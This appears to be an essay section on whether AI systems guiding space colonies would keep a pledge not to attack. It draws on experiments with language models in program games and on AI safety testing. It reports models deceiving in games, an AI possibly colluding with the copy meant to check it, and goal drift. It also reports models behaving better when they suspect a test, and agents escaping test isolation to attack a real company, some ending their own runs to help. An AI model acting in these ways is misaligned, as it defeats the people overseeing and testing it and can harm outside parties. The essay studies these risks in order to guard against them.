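Program games show what players could achieve if they could read each other's code, and recent experiments test whether language models can read it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models had to predict whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even when the program's name gave no clue. A colony with the same accuracy would misjudge about one in eight of its neighbours.

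The same study had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games. Some copies were told to maximize their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The researchers then simulated evolution, with the more successful types becoming more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers drove out both. So honest programs can survive among programs that read each other, depending on the game and the starting population.

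*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* is closer to first contact, since it starts from two species of very unequal power meeting in deep space. The stronger side reads the weaker side's strategy, written in ordinary English, and either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model reads both strategies and decides what the stronger side's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played all the others and itself. The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it, and scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

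Always sharing resembles an unconditional pledge, and whether it survived depended on the other strategies in the simulation. Some strategies punished anyone who shared with exploiters, including the unconditional sharers. Others protected them by taking from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Exploiting the sharers was worthwhile only if they outnumbered the protectors by more than about five to one. When the simulation strongly favoured high scorers, the unconditional sharers went extinct in about 80% of random starting mixes and ended up protected in about 20%. Colonies with an unconditional pledge would therefore be much safer if other colonies promised to punish whoever attacked them.

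Players in the game cannot act against their published text, so the game does not address how to show a stranger which program is really running. Also, if two players each share only if the other would, their strategies are consistent with both sharing or both taking, and don't determine which happens. The language model that judged the game chose sharing, but two colonies would have no such judge.

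Formal proof is an alternative to experiment, but it has been slow even for tiny programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to work out how programs that reason about each other behave. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of code, mostly written by AI agents, and the outcomes of some pairings remain unsettled.

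Suppose colony A attacks unless it can prove that its neighbour will hold back, while colony B holds back unless it can prove that its neighbour will attack. If both can search for proofs of the same length, A attacks and B does not, because their mirror-image rules make them act in opposite ways and A never holds back against an attacker. Critch (2022) had left this pairing as an open problem in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, which showed that such games often have surprising outcomes even when each side can see all of the other's procedures. A colony that assumes its neighbours are peaceful should therefore expect to lose to one that assumes they are hostile, unless it can defend itself.

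Duclaux and colleagues also ran games in which each program saw only part of the other. The more the programs could see of each other, the more cooperation the games could sustain. This could help colonies trust each other, but the researchers see it as a danger, because an AI might cooperate in the same way with the AI that is supposed to check it. The frozen copy of the launch-day AI has that checking role. If it understands the colony's AI well and shares its origins, the two may easily agree on something the makers would have forbidden.

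### How well current systems keep to their limits

A pledge must also survive long stretches of ordinary work. Goal drift is an AI's gradual departure from the goal it received. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every language-model agent it tested drifted more when the task was long, required it to adapt, and put it under adversarial pressure.

Newer agents do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund and mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when they took over the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the goal. A daughter colony that inherits its parent's archive would be in the same position. Before launch, testers could give the AI a fabricated history in which an earlier colony made a series of small exceptions to the pledge, and see whether the AI returns to the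 original text.

Tests are less informative if the AI recognizes them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the models often noticed that they might be in a test, which made them behave better. If a seed's AI recognized 90% of tests and always behaved well in them, but attacked in 5% of the cases it took to be real, testers would see an attack rate of 0.5% when the true rate was 5%. Real encounters would also be hard to imitate, because an AI with its own telescopes could check whether the simulated sky was consistent.

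Models also improve unevenly from one version to the next. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, stays within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model also became harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which leaves outsiders with less evidence to check that claim. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within scope in internal tests.

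Testing can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. Makers testing a seed's willingness to attack should therefore keep it away from real weapons and launchers, and not count a thousand copies as a thousand independent tests.

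### When a reviewer should refuse a launch

Someone independent of the makers should be able to stop the launch, and should do so if any of these conditions holds:

- **The AI broke the pledge in any test**, including tests with a deadline, a false alarm or an accident. GPT-5.2 held back only while it had time.
- **Anyone has changed the AI or the pledge since the last full round of tests.** GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a successor can be worse at keeping to its limits.
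- **The AI behaves better when it recognizes a test**, or the testers can't tell whether it does.
- **A copy adopts the drift in the records it inherits.** One faulty colony could then pass its excuses to every descendant.
- **The AI can talk its frozen original into approving an attack**, or can control what the original sees.
- **The AI stops protecting beings in the stored cases when testers describe them as software or as some unfamiliar kind of mind.** It could then keep the pledge's words and still destroy a civilization.
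- **The seed keeps building copies after testers damage its instruments.** Its descendants might be unable to detect the life they are supposed to protect.
- **Whoever captures the seed could use it to change the pledge in other colonies, enter their systems or shut them down.**
- **Its border or penalty rules conflict with those of a seed from Earth that is already on its way.** Two colonies could then go to war while each kept its own pledge.
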